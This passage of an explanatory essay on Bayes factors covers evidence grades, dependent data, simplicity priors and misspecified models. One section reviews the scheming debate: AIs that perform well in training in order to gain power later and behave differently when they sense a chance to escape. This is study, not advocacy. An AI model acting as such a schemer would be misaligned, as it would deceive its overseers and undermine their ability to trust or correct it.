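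### Mercury's orbit as a benchmark

Mercury's orbit gives a better feel for the numbers than the adjectives do. The orbit's long axis turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 41.6 arcseconds a century in the measurement used here, with a standard error of 2.0. General relativity predicts an excess of 43.0 and has no constant that can be adjusted to fit. In the 1920s some respected theorists still preferred to repair Newton's theory, for instance by letting gravity weaken with distance to the power $2+\epsilon$ instead of 2. An $\epsilon$ of about 0.00000015 reproduces the observed excess exactly.

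Jefferys and Berger, in *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, used this contest to show how Bayesian reasoning penalises such a repair. (William Jefferys is not Harold Jeffreys, despite the name.) The altered law could have produced an excess of almost any size, in either direction. Suppose its prior for the excess is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ arcseconds. The Bayes factor in favour of relativity is then

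$$B=\frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+2^2}}{2}\,\exp\left(\frac{41.6^2}{2(\tau^2+2^2)}-\frac{1.4^2}{2\cdot2^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=50$ this comes to about 28. Halving $\tau$ gives 39 and doubling it gives 43. No $\tau$ gives a value below about 27, so the width of the prior, a usual point of dispute, hardly matters here. A rival theory that had predicted exactly 41.6 would have been favored over relativity by 1.3 to 1, but the altered law predicted no particular value.

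So the evidence from Mercury's orbit, one of the best-known confirmations in physics, is grade 3, "strong", and well short of decisive. That seems about right for a single number with a 5 per cent error. There was other evidence for relativity, such as the bending of starlight, and Bayes factors multiply when the errors are unrelated. An experiment that favoured one account of AI progress by 28 to 1 would provide evidence as strong as Mercury's orbit did, provided its error bar were equally trustworthy.

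### How often the grades could mislead

A grade would mean more if it came with an error rate, and a piece of simple mathematics supplies an upper limit on one. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and assigns definite probabilities to the data. The average value of the Bayes factor against it is then

$$\sum_D P(D\mid H_0)\,\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_0)}=\sum_D P(D\mid H_1)=1.$$

The sum runs over every data set that is possible under the null. When the null is true, the Bayes factor against it is never negative and averages 1, so it has at most a 10 per cent chance of reaching 10 and at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, the threshold for "decisive" evidence. The actual chance is often much lower. In the memorisation test with a hundred pairs and the uniform prior, a factor of 10 or more against a true null occurs about 0.35 per cent of the time.

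Statisticians call a quantity with this property an e-value. Evans (2024) explains in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* that the limit holds even if a researcher keeps collecting data until the result looks good, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value. But it requires that the rival's parameter prior was fixed before the data came in, and that the null correctly describes how the data arise.

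A cosmology simulation seems at first to contradict this reassuring picture. In *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison*, Nesseris and García-Bellido (2013) generated 31 noisy points from a smooth curve with three constants, then fitted polynomials to them. They expected a polynomial with 14 parameters to lose badly to one with 4. Under one choice of prior, the Bayes factor between them was only about 3.3. Under another, polynomials with 4 and 10 parameters tied. The curve that had generated the points also lost to polynomials of up to roughly the twelfth order, by margins that count as strong evidence.

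They then repeated the exercise with points from a parabola. This time the 4-parameter polynomial beat the 14-parameter one by about 245 to 1, but beat a 12-parameter one by only about 3 to 1. Nesseris and García-Bellido conclude that the scale is prone both to rejecting true hypotheses and to sparing false ones. They direct this criticism at the thresholds and not at the Bayes factor itself. (The thresholds they test are 3, 20 and 150, which are Kass and Raftery's.)

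The study gives no error rates, since those would require many simulated data sets and each of its examples comes from one. It is also seriously flawed as a test of Jeffreys, because it centred its flat priors on the best-fitting values and made them only three or seven standard errors wide, so the priors already depended on the data. A prior three standard errors wide penalises an extra parameter by a factor of about 1.4 if that parameter is uncorrelated with the others, while a prior a hundred standard errors wide would penalise it by about 40. Priors built the study's way therefore remove most of the penalty that the method relies on, and the limit on error rates no longer applies. It is also odd to call the factor of 3 a failure, because a factor of 3 means that the data barely distinguish the two polynomials. The study does show that readers can't tell from the label on a Bayes factor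 whether it was computed badly.

### Can any fixed scale measure strength?

Evans's more basic objection is that the same number can mean different things in different problems, so no universal scale exists. In his example, someone draws one item at random from a million and reveals only that it belongs to a particular group of a thousand. For each member of that group, the probability of being the drawn item rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a ratio of 1,000. (The Bayes factor, being a ratio of odds, is 1,001.) On Jeffreys's scale this is decisive evidence that any given member is the item drawn, but it almost certainly isn't, and Evans calls the evidence very weak.

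This depends on what "strength" means. Evans measures it by the posterior probability, which is how strongly one should believe the conclusion after seeing the evidence. No scale for Bayes factors could measure strength in that sense, because the posterior also depends on the prior odds. If a reliable tip had already made our item as probable as all the others put together, the same factor of 1,001 would make the odds 1,001 to 1 in its favour.

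The example shows that "decisive" is a bad name for a grade, because it sounds like a verdict, but it doesn't refute the Bayes factor as a measure of how far evidence should move us. The name does little harm when the null has a prior probability of one half, which is what Jeffreys mostly gave it. Somebody searching a million training documents for the source of a model's odd behaviour is much closer to Evans's situation. A filter that cuts the million to a thousand is very useful, but it still leaves a thousand candidates.

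In one sense, a Bayes factor also means the same thing in every subject. The statistician Richard Royall calibrated evidence with an urn that holds either only white balls or half white and half black, where each ball goes back after it is drawn. Every white ball doubles the odds on "only white", so three in a row give a factor of 8 and five give 32, Royall's two benchmarks. Jeffreys's "decisive" takes seven. Evans considers Royall's benchmarks arbitrary too, and the points at which a label changes certainly are, but a factor of 8 always shifts the odds exactly as much as three white balls in a row.

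Evans also recommends calculating in advance the probability that a planned study will favour the wrong hypothesis, which is good advice even for people who keep the grades. Suppose memorisation makes the original question win 60 per cent of the time. With a hundred pairs and the uniform prior, the memorisation test would favour "no memorisation" about 54 per cent of the time. With a thousand pairs, the chance of that mistake is below one in ten thousand.

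### Counting the same evidence many times

An analyst can multiply Bayes factors from separate observations only if each factor takes account of the earlier observations. If both hypotheses treat dependent data as independent, the analyst counts the same evidence more than once. Dependent data are common in AI research. Benchmark questions often share a template or a source text. The tokens (words or parts of words) in a model's answer depend on one another, so once a model has started to refuse a request, the next two hundred tokens mostly follow from that start. Models from one family share training data and methods, so if ten of them improve after the same change, the results are not ten independent confirmations.

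The size of the error is easy to underestimate. Suppose the memorisation test has 1,000 pairs, but they come from 50 templates with 20 variants each, and all the variants of a template give the same result. The original wins in 30 templates, and so in 600 pairs. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent gets

$$K=1001\binom{1000}{600}\frac{1}{2^{1000}}\approx4.6\times10^{-8},$$

or about 22 million to 1 in favour of memorisation. Counting templates instead gives

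$$K=51\binom{50}{30}\frac{1}{2^{50}}\approx2.1,$$

which slightly favours "no memorisation". (If the alternative allows only win rates above one half, the second figure is about 1.2.) The win rate is 60 per cent in both calculations. But it lies 6.3 standard errors from one half in the first and only 1.4 in the second, so evidence far beyond grade 5 turns into no evidence at all.

This can happen even if the variants aren't perfect copies. If the thousand pairs fell into ten groups of a hundred, with a correlation of 0.19 between results in the same group, their average would be as uncertain as the average of 50 independent pairs. Mild correlation in large groups is easy to miss, and adding more questions from the same groups would help very little.

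The error lies in treating twenty variants of one template as independent, not in Bayes's rule. A marginal likelihood is a product of forecasts, each made with the earlier results known. A sensible forecaster who had seen the result on one variant would be nearly sure of the other nineteen, so those would add almost nothing to the evidence for either hypothesis. An analyst can fix this by including the dependence in both hypotheses or by treating the template as the unit of evidence. The right unit depends on the claim. It may be the template for a claim about one model, but the model family for a claim about language models in general, in which case a huge benchmark could amount to four or five observations.

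Support for one model over another can far exceed the 4.6 log units that Jeffreys's scale requires for "decisive" evidence. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared four statistical models of how children's vocabularies grow, using parents' reports on 1,841 children in five data sets. The simplest model assumes that language experience counts equally at every age. The fullest lets later experience count for more, by an amount that differs from child to child. The fullest model scored between 24,628 and 154,678 log units higher than the simplest, depending on the data set.

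These scores come from predicting left-out responses, so they are not marginal likelihoods, but they add up over responses in the same way. In one of the English data sets, the fullest model scored 7,880 log units higher than its nearest competitor, in which all children share the same acceleration. That is an advantage of about 0.016 per response over roughly half a million responses from 639 children. A child's responses are closely related, and a left-out word is fairly easy to predict from the same child's other words.

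Frank also ran a harder test, in which the models had to forecast a child's next vocabulary report, three months ahead. It covered 371 Norwegian children from a data set in which the fullest model had led that competitor by 5,702 log units. With two earlier reports per child, the fullest model did worse by 32 log units per child, and with five the two were tied. There were too few reports per child to estimate each child's own rate of acceleration precisely. The evidence for acceleration itself was much stronger in this test. With five earlier reports, the model with a shared acceleration beat one with none by 248 log units per child, with a standard error of 11 calculated across children, and gave better forecasts for 92 per cent of them.

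## Prior odds and the preference for simple laws

Sometimes a Bayes factor is exactly 1, and the choice between two hypotheses rests entirely on the prior odds. Jeffreys described such a case on the third page of *Theory of Probability*. A falling body obeys the law $s=a+ut+\frac12gt^2$, where $s$ is distance and $t$ is time, and someone has checked its position at the moments $t_1,\dots,t_n$. The law

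$$s=a+ut+\tfrac12gt^2+f(t)(t-t_1)\cdots(t-t_n)$$

fits those measurements equally well, whatever the function $f$ is, because the extra term is zero at every moment of measurement. Robert and colleagues think this may be the earliest discussion of the conceptual difficulties of choosing between models. The Occam factor doesn't help here. If someone fixes $f(t)$ at 7, say, the odd law has exactly as many adjustable quantities as the ordinary one, and both have the same marginal likelihood. Nobody would take the odd law seriously, but the reason has to lie in the prior odds.

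### Ranking laws by complexity

Wrinch and Jeffreys's answer was the simplicity postulate. In Jeffreys's words, which *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) quotes, "the simpler laws have the greater prior probabilities". To turn this into numbers, he gave each law a complexity $m=1,2,3,\dots$ and looked for prior probabilities that add up to 1 over the whole endless list. He suggested $2^{-m}$, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and $6/(\pi^2m^2)$, which gives about 0.61, 0.15, 0.07 and so on. (If several laws have the same complexity, they must share that slice.)

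Jeffreys's only reason for these two formulas was that their sums converge, and they can give very different prior odds. The first formula favors a law of complexity 3 over a law of complexity 20 by 131,072 to 1, and the second favors it by 44 to 1. Anyone who spreads a total probability of 1 over an infinite list of laws must give very little to those far down the list, so the postulate's substantive claim is the order in which the laws are listed.

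Jeffreys defined the complexity $m$ only for differential equations. After clearing the equation of roots and fractions, he added its order (how many times it differentiates), its degree (the highest power) and the absolute values of its coefficients. A body at rest obeys $ds/dt=0$, which has complexity 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a body moving at constant speed obeys $d^2s/dt^2=0$, which has complexity 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

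This rule has the strange result that a law's prior probability can depend on the units used. Suppose a quantity grows according to $dy/dt=y$, with time in seconds. This law has a complexity of 4. With time in minutes, the same law is $dy/dt=60y$ and has a complexity of 63. Under the $2^{-m}$ prior, the change of units makes the law about $6\times10^{17}$ times less probable. Jeffreys saw that $m$ was hard to define, and according to Robert and colleagues he dropped the idea almost as soon as he had raised it.

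Jeffreys returned to the even split of his 1935 tests, which gave each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. For a nested series, such as a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic, he suggested that each hypothesis should start with half the probability of the one before. The even split strongly favours simplicity, because it gives a single exact value as much probability as all the other values together. In a 1983 interview that Etz and Wagenmakers quote, Jeffreys named this division of the prior as his main contribution to statistics.

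### Charging for complexity twice

Bayesian writers call both the simplicity postulate and the Occam factor "Occam's razor", but *A Parsimonious Tour* distinguishes them. An analyst applies the postulate before seeing any data, whereas the Occam factor arises from the marginal likelihood even if the hypotheses have equal prior probabilities. An analyst can legitimately use both, provided that each penalty has its own justification.

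Giving complex laws low prior odds can penalize the same complexity twice, as MacKay's number sequence from earlier shows. The cubic formula lost by forty million to 1 because its coefficients could have taken so many values. Forty million is about 25 bits, where each bit is a factor of 2. If an analyst also gives the cubic low prior odds because its coefficients take about 25 more bits to write down, the penalty is squared and the margin rises to $1.6\times10^{15}$ to 1. To avoid this, one can either compare fully specified formulas and give the long ones low prior odds, or compare whole families of formulas and average over their coefficients. Jeffreys's factor of 2 for each extra term in a nested series is too small for this double counting to distort the odds much.

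### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the simplicity postulate contradicted probability theory. A law with extra free parameters contains the simpler law as a special case, and a special case is never more probable than the general claim. For example, a circle is an ellipse whose two axes are equal, so "the orbit is a circle" can't be more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse". *Laws of Physics* (2023) makes the same point in terms of sets. If one law permits everything that another permits, and more, the stricter law can't be more probable.

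A special case can't be more probable than the general law that includes it, but Jeffreys's tests don't violate this rule. For example, they compare a circle with an ellipse whose axes are unequal, and these exclude each other. If each has a probability of one half, then "an ellipse, circles included" has a probability of 1, which is higher than the circle's. Excluding circles from the ellipse hypothesis doesn't change the calculations, because removing a single value from a smooth parameter prior leaves the marginal likelihood the same. Similarly, "compute alone caused the speed-up" and "compute and reasoning training both contributed" are rival explanations only if the second rules out a zero contribution from reasoning training.

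This reply removes the contradiction but doesn't show that the circle should have a prior probability as high as one half. For a real planet, that is too high, because the pull of the other planets makes a perfectly circular orbit almost impossible. Putting a lump of probability on an exact value requires some reason to expect that value.

*Laws of Physics* instead proposes that simplicity is a guide to which propositions are laws of nature, not to which are true. If it is a law that planets move in circles, it doesn't follow that "planets move in ellipses" is a second law, so Popper's inequality no longer applies. But this version may not supply the numerical prior odds that an analyst needs to multiply by a Bayes factor. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) describes the link between simplicity and probability as a comparative ranking, and warns that a prior that sums to 1 over all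 possible laws may be too much to ask for.

### When there are thousands of candidates

Equal priors cause a different problem when the list of hypotheses is long. *A Parsimonious Tour* gives the example of 10,000 genes, any of which might affect some trait. Nearly all of the $2^{10,000}$ possible sets of relevant genes contain about half the genes, so giving every set the same prior, though it seems fair, in effect assumes that 5,000 genes matter, give or take a hundred. According to *A Parsimonious Tour*, it is more reasonable to favour models with a moderate number of variables.

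One way to do so is to spread the prior evenly over the number of genes that matter, then divide each number's share evenly among the sets of that size. The prior odds of "only gene 4,071 matters" to "no gene matters" are then 1 to 10,000. The same arithmetic applies when an engineer searches 10,000 internal features of an AI model for the one that causes an odd behavior.

The usual corrections to p-values depend on how many tests were run, but this one doesn't. An engineer who tests only one feature, picked at random, should still start from odds of 1 to 10,000. An engineer who tests all of them can start a particular feature at higher odds if she already had good independent grounds to suspect it.

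### Description length

The modern substitute for $m$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen general-purpose computer. A hypothesis whose shortest program has $L$ bits gets a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. For comparison, it takes about 13.3 bits to pick out one item from 10,000, and $2^{-13.3}$ is about 1 in 10,000. This prior works for any hypothesis that can be written as a program, so it covers far more than differential equations. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so analysts have to use rough stand-ins, such as the size of a compressed file.

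It also has the same problem as the choice between seconds and minutes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another, so a simplicity prior partly reflects a choice of representation. A description's length likewise depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing languages alters the length by at most the length of the translator. Theorists often dismiss this difference as "only a constant".

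The constant can be much larger than Jeffreys's threshold for decisive evidence, which is less than 7 bits. If a change of language makes one hypothesis 100 bits longer (about a dozen characters of ordinary text) and leaves its rival alone, the prior odds move by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Cancelling that shift would take about fifteen independent results at Jeffreys's threshold, all favoring the hypothesis that became longer.

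The choice of language matters less when two hypotheses make different forecasts and data keep arriving. A hundred observations that each favour the true hypothesis by 2 to 1 are enough to offset a 100-bit disadvantage in its prior odds. One more measurement at a new moment would probably refute the odd law of falling bodies. But if two hypotheses agree about every observation anyone can make, no amount of data will reduce the effect of the choice of language.

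### Counting the motives an AI might have

The dispute over AI motives comes close to that situation. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A competent schemer would behave in training much like an AI that simply wanted what its trainers reward, so good behaviour there has a Bayes factor close to 1. Much of the argument has therefore been about priors.

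One argument for expecting schemers is based on counting possible goals. Suppose trainers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An honest coin-collector needs one fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could want paperclips, staples or universal happiness, since collecting coins now might help it gain power later to pursue any of these long-term goals. More possible goals lead to scheming than to honest coin-collecting, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

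Carlsmith doesn't accept this "strict" version, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual model. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio matters little if Bob prefers Mexican food. In another example, schemer-like goals outnumber the others by $2^{100}$ to 1. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. He is persuaded instead by a "hazy" version: many routes lead to scheming, and nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them all, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

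Carlsmith's strict counting argument is about the network's odds, while his hazy counting argument is about the analyst's. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled, and he doesn't specify how much weight counts as substantial.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. In an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible sums. The number of ways to answer all the other sums has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get nearly every sum wrong. The counting argument implies that the network should have learned nonsense, but it learned to add. Networks can represent such nonsense, though ordinary training doesn't lead them to it. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples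 and no better than chance on new ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Belrose and Pope reject the hazy argument for the same reason, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The parody works against anyone who counts *functions*, meaning complete sets of answers, but as critics pointed out in the comments on the essay, it is much weaker against someone who counts the settings of a network's parameters. Suppose a network's settings are a string of $N$ bits, and a behaviour fixes only $L$ of them. The other $N-L$ bits are free, so $2^{N-L}$ settings produce that behaviour, which is a fraction $2^{-L}$ of all settings. Counting settings therefore gives the same result as a simplicity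 prior over behaviours. A rule for addition is short, while an arbitrary table of 100 million answers takes about 179 megabytes, so someone who counts settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

I take that to be a good answer to the parody, though it doesn't restore the original conclusion.

Nobody has measured how many bits of a real network each motive uses, so we can't tell whether schemers are common among the settings.

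### Which simplicity?

Supporters of the scheming argument also state it in terms of simplicity. Because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, training can produce one with a very simple goal, whereas an honest AI needs the particular goal that its trainers reward. The researcher Evan Hubinger, who developed this argument, measures simplicity by the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith objects that this length depends on the language, and he doubts that the constant bounding the difference between languages is always safe to ignore. He prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's parameters a goal takes up.

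On that measure the schemer's advantage looks tiny. Both kinds of AI need to understand what their trainers want, so the schemer saves only the parameters that mark one concept rather than another as the goal. Even with $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith thinks the schemer's extra reasoning would outweigh this saving. If that reasoning takes ten of the 10,000 steps available for each input, it uses 0.1 per cent of the computation.

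But the same 50 bits would be overwhelming under a description-length prior, where they amount to odds of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$ to 1. Whether the saving is negligible or decisive depends on how strongly actual training favours simplicity, and neither side has an estimate of that. Carlsmith notes that if the preference were very strong, training would tend to produce the simplest long-term goal of all, perhaps "maximise hydrogen", even in an AI that had only ever been rewarded for gold coins. He finds this hard to believe.

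Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If it means a short description in a language that gives short names to likely things, then "simpler" just means "likelier", and the argument assumes its conclusion. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and avoids it too. Belrose and Pope prefer to look at the biases of real networks, which favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle sign that it could escape, so they think this bias counts against scheming. In a later comment, Belrose expected the networks' bias to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Their claim is therefore about the behaviour of the whole network, while the simplicity argument is about a goal on its own.

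### The argument since 2024

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) comes closer to applying Bayes's rule to the dispute. It describes three sorts of AI that could all do about as well as possible in training: schemers, "fitness-seekers" that want reward or something close to it, and patchworks of narrower habits that together earn high reward. The choice between them therefore depends on what the paper calls "implicit priors". Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers. Speed favours fitness-seekers over schemers, and may favour patchworks over both. Simplicity may favour schemers and fitness-seekers over patchworks, but it doesn't clearly separate the first two because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes, each has one goal that applies everywhere. These three considerations can't be combined into odds without weights for each.

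The difference matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once an AI is in use. Sometimes a small change to training can separate the candidates. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. The two goals lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else, so prior odds matter much less. A capable schemer would be harder to identify this way, because it would try to give the rewarded response wherever the coin was.

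*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the principle of indifference with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the whole disc. "At random" has no meaning until someone specifies the procedure, and the same is true for a random AI goal.

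One commenter replied that human-friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable description. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could build something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The commenter also argued that anyone willing to bet on the outcome has a probability for it, whether or not they can defend it. That seems right, but such a probability is a personal judgement and does not come from counting.

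The published figures are judgements of this sort. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. He says he is "pulling a number from my gut". Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent is for future AI systems in general, so the two figures are not estimates of quite the same thing. If both applied to one model, the prior odds would differ by a factor of about 333. A test result 100 times as probable from a schemer as from an honest model would raise a prior probability of 25 per cent to 97 per cent, but one of 0.1 per cent to only 9 per cent.

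## When none of the listed explanations is true

A Bayes factor compares only the listed hypotheses, so it can't show whether the true one is missing. The last calculation, which raised the probability of scheming from 25 to 97 per cent, assumed that the model was either a schemer or honest. Suppose it could also be a fitness-seeker, which was as probable as a schemer before the test and would produce the same result just as often. The Bayes factor of 100 between schemer and honest model would stay the same, but the probability of scheming would be only about 50 per cent.

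### A decisive win for a false hypothesis

In an invented example, a laboratory improves one copy of a model with extra compute and another with reasoning training. It then collects 1,000 unrelated questions that exactly one of the two copies can solve. The reasoning-trained copy should solve 60 per cent of them under the reasoning account and 40 per cent under the compute account. In fact the two techniques work equally well, and the true rate is 50 per cent.

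Suppose the reasoning-trained copy solves 510. Each question it solves multiplies the odds on the reasoning account by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one it misses divides them by 1.5. The Bayes factor in favour of the reasoning account is therefore

$$1.5^{\,510-490}=1.5^{20}\approx3{,}325.$$

That is far beyond "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale. But 510 is an ordinary result if the true rate is 50 per cent, and a hypothesis with that rate would have made the data about 13 million times as probable as the winning hypothesis did.

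A factor of 3,325 is actually small for this set-up. The gap between solved and missed questions drifts at random, and its typical size is the square root of the number of questions, about 32 here. The factor is 1.5 raised to that gap, so more data usually make it more extreme. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out the same problem for a fair coin and two hypotheses that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from even odds, 1,000 tosses give one of the hypotheses a probability above 99 per cent in about 73 per cent of data sets. A million tosses do so in more than 99 per cent of them. Each hypothesis wins half the time. (The earlier limit on error rates doesn't apply, because neither hypothesis is true.)

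Exact ties are rare, and with enough data the less wrong hypothesis does win. If $g$ is the true distribution and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two hypotheses, each with its parameters at their best values, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows on average by

$$D_2-D_1,\qquad\text{where}\quad D_k=\sum_x g(x)\ln\frac{g(x)}{f_k(x)},$$

for each observation. $D_k$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a hypothesis's log probability for an observation falls short of what the true distribution would give.

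It can take a lot of data for the better of two false hypotheses to win reliably. Suppose a coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.42 or 0.6. Their log-likelihoods fall short of the true hypothesis's by an average of 0.0130 and 0.0204 per toss. After 1,000 tosses the better hypothesis leads by 7.4 log units on average, but chance typically moves the total by 11.5 in either direction. Yang and Zhu found that the worse hypothesis gets a probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of such data sets, and that this risk stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 tosses. The problem arises only when the two hypotheses err in opposite directions, so if the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, the better one wins reliably.

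Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer family trees of species from DNA. The resulting probabilities are so often 100 per cent that many papers report only the exceptions, yet different analyses of the same species can give conflicting trees, each with near certainty. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why. In one of their simulations, the true tree was among the candidates, but every candidate was assessed under the false assumption that all sites in the DNA change at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree got a probability above 99 per cent in 16.6 per cent of data sets.

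An explanation such as "reasoning training caused the speed-up" gives the data no definite probability until an analyst adds assumptions about noise, timing and the difficulty of the tests. A correct explanation can lose because one of these assumptions is wrong. Understating the noise is especially harmful. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the measurements come from an unbiased balance, and the hypotheses are that it reads too high or too low. If the analyst has the noise right, one hypothesis gets a probability above 99 per cent in about 2 per cent of large data sets. By Yang and Zhu's formula, that share rises to about 44 per cent if the analyst assumes a third of the real noise.

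This overconfidence also occurs with real data. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience that assigned nearly all the probability to one model, although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The obvious repair is to add a hypothesis $C$, "something else", to the list. Philosophers call it the catch-all. The probability of the first hypothesis then becomes

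$$P(H_1\mid D)=\frac{P(H_1)P(D\mid H_1)}{P(H_1)P(D\mid H_1)+P(H_2)P(D\mid H_2)+P(C)P(D\mid C)}.$$

We can't calculate $P(D\mid C)$, because it is an average over every unlisted explanation, weighted by prior probability, and we haven't thought of all those explanations. We can still calculate the Bayes factor between $H_1$ and $H_2$, because the catch-all cancels out of it, but not the posterior probability of either one, which depends on $P(D\mid C)$.

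The example of the 1,000 questions is unusual because the catch-all explanation, "something else", can only mean a different success rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the catch-all gives each possible number of correct answers a probability of 1/1,001. The observed number is then about 600,000 times as probable under the catch-all as under the reasoning account. Even with a prior probability of only 1 per cent, the catch-all would end with more than 99.9 per cent. In the dispute over AI progress, however, "something else" includes better training data, faults in the index and causes no one has yet imagined, and there is no agreed way to spread probability over them.

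Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that adding "none of the above" is more than a small technical fix, because it would generally change the other probabilities substantially, even if its marginal likelihood could be calculated. A forum post on disputes about AI, *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, recommends having at least one concrete hypothesis, and ideally two, that explain most of the evidence before talking about updating.

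When somebody thinks of a new explanation, the analyst can add it and recalculate. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this "extending the conversation", according to *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025). The Bayes factors between the old explanations stay the same, but the probability of each old explanation must fall because the new one takes a share of the total.

### Keeping a law until something better turns up

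Jeffreys thought a law could be worth keeping even if it didn't fit perfectly. In *Theory of Probability* he asked what use it was to reject a hypothesis without some idea of what to put in its place. His example was Newton's law of gravitation, which had unexplained errors from the start. Jupiter strays from its simple orbit by up to 1,196 arcseconds and Saturn by up to 2,908, over a cycle of 880 years, and a century passed before Laplace showed that Newton's law could account for this. Jeffreys thought a modern significance test would have rejected the law at every date in its history. Yet it kept leading to better predictions, and by the time Einstein's theory replaced it, observations agreed with it 300 times as well as Newton knew.

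Jeffreys asked whether an alternative was "likely to give an improvement in representing future data". The alternative also had to be precise enough to make checkable predictions, so "something else" doesn't qualify. Until there is such an alternative, scientists should record the existing law's failures and use their size to judge how far wrong its predictions might be. On this view, an analyst can keep using an imperfect account of AI progress, as long as nobody takes "the best so far" to mean "probably true".

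A failed prediction may also count against an extra assumption rather than against the law. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) analyses Uranus, which strayed from its predicted path in a regular pattern. Adding an unseen planet made the observations far more probable without any change to Newton's law. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846, close to its calculated position.

Astronomers proposed Neptune to explain data they already had. Jeffreys's rule allows this, because a Bayes factor doesn't depend on when someone stated the hypothesis. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, and it still counts in favour of relativity because the theory had no constant to adjust.

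Problems arise when someone bases a hypothesis on the data it is meant to explain. In the extreme case, someone looks at the results for the 1,000 questions and proposes that this exact sequence of solved and missed questions was inevitable. The data have a probability of 1 under that hypothesis and $2^{-1000}$ under a success rate of 50 per cent, so the Bayes factor is $2^{1000}$ in its favour. But before the test there was no reason to single out this sequence from the $2^{1000}$ possible ones. If the corresponding hypotheses share the prior probability equally, each gets at most $2^{-1000}$, which cancels the whole advantage.

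In most cases, the right penalty is harder to determine because nobody knows how many other explanations the inventor would have accepted. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that Bayes's rule doesn't specify how much to believe a hypothesis that someone created to fit the data. Its solution is the description-length prior, which lowers the prior probability of an explanation that merely stores the data for every bit it stores. This is sound in principle, but the prior still depends on the choice of programming language.

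A practical alternative, which follows from Jeffreys's emphasis on future data, is to treat a good fit to old results as a reason to run a new test, and to count only the new results. This matters when investigating why a model misbehaved, because investigators tend to add possible explanations as the evidence comes in.

### Checking models instead of ranking them

Gelman and Shalizi would mostly avoid assigning probabilities to models. They argue that everyone in social science knows all the models in use are false, and that more data would be enough to reject any of them. In their view, a researcher needs to learn *how* a model fails. Their method is to fit the model, use it to simulate new data sets, and check whether these resemble the real one in the respects that matter.

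Applied to the 1,000 questions, this check shows that both accounts fail, even if the analyst hasn't thought of a third. Under the reasoning account, simulated tests would typically give 600 solved questions, plus or minus about 15, and would give 510 or fewer about once in 200 million tries. The compute account fits even worse, because its expected count is 400.

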